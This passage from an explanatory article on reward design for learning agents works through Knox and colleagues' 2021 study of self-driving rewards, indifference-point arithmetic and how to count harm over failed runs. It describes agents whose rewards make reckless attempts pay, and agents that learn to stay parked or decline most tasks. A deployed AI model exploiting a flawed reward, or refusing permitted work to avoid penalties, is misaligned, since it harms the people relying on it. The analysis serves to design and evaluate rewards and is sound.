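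| Limit on average harm | Yes | Yes | Not if the limit is too strict or the penalty overshoots |
| Unconditional penalty with a deposit and a floor at zero | Until the deposit runs out | Below (b + D)/λ | Better with a small deposit |

The most promising way to penalize damage seems to be a penalty on failed runs that starts below full strength and rises to it during training. It applies to every failed run from the start, and the developer can set it low enough that trying remains worthwhile. None of the experiments above tests it on harmful actions, so only the arithmetic supports it.

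### Testing the reward before training

A developer can find some of these faults without training anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared how published rewards for self-driving cars scored three trips: reaching the destination, crashing halfway there, and staying parked. Of the nine rewards with enough detail to compare, seven scored the crash higher than staying parked.

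They then calculated each reward's indifference point, the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

score for staying parked = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

Suppose a car scores 10 for arriving, −40 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the car completes 80% of its trips, or four successful trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway through, driving has the higher expected score as long as the car crashes less than once every 45 km. To raise that threshold to 100,000 km, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 100,000 points.

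None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The same test exposes a success-only penalty. Suppose a coding agent scores 10 for a clean repair and 0 for doing nothing, and a failed repair can destroy files worth 100 points. Under a success-only penalty, the disaster also scores 0, so the indifference point is zero and attempting the repair scores better than doing nothing at any chance of success. An unconditional penalty scores the disaster at −100, which raises the indifference point to a 91% chance of success, or ten repairs per disaster. The owner can then say whether ten repairs are worth one disaster, which is easier than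 choosing λ directly. To check for abandonment, the developer can compare the score for finishing after serious harm with the score for stopping at that point.

A realistic penalty for crashes might teach an inexperienced driving agent to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or setting the penalty low at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A gradual increase might have kept the λ = 20 run in Reinforced Hesitation from failing, since the same model learned a useful policy at λ = 10.

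### Counting the cost of every run

After training, the developer can add up the harm from all runs, including failures, and divide by the number of successes. In a hypothetical comparison, three agents are each given the same 100 tasks. Agent C attempts the ten easiest and declines the rest.

| Agent | Successes | Harm in successful runs | Harm in failed runs | Harm per successful run | Total harm per success | Value of successes minus all harm |
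|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 240 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 330 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 400 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The developer should report total harm per success, including harm from failed runs, together with the number of successes on a fixed set of tasks. If the developer counts only successful runs, Agent A looks better than Agent B because it completes more tasks and does half as much harm per completed task. Including the failed runs reverses that ranking. The number of successes is also needed because Agent C has the lowest total harm per success, although it does almost nothing.

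Measures of driving safety have a similar weakness. California requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel per disengagement, when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a safety driver who takes over more readily can prevent collisions but make this figure worse. An agent that often stops to ask for help could likewise have a low completion rate but do very little harm.

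Rare disasters are the hardest harms to count. If an agent destroys files worth 1,000 units once in every 1,000 runs, that adds an average of 1 unit of harm per run, but a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.
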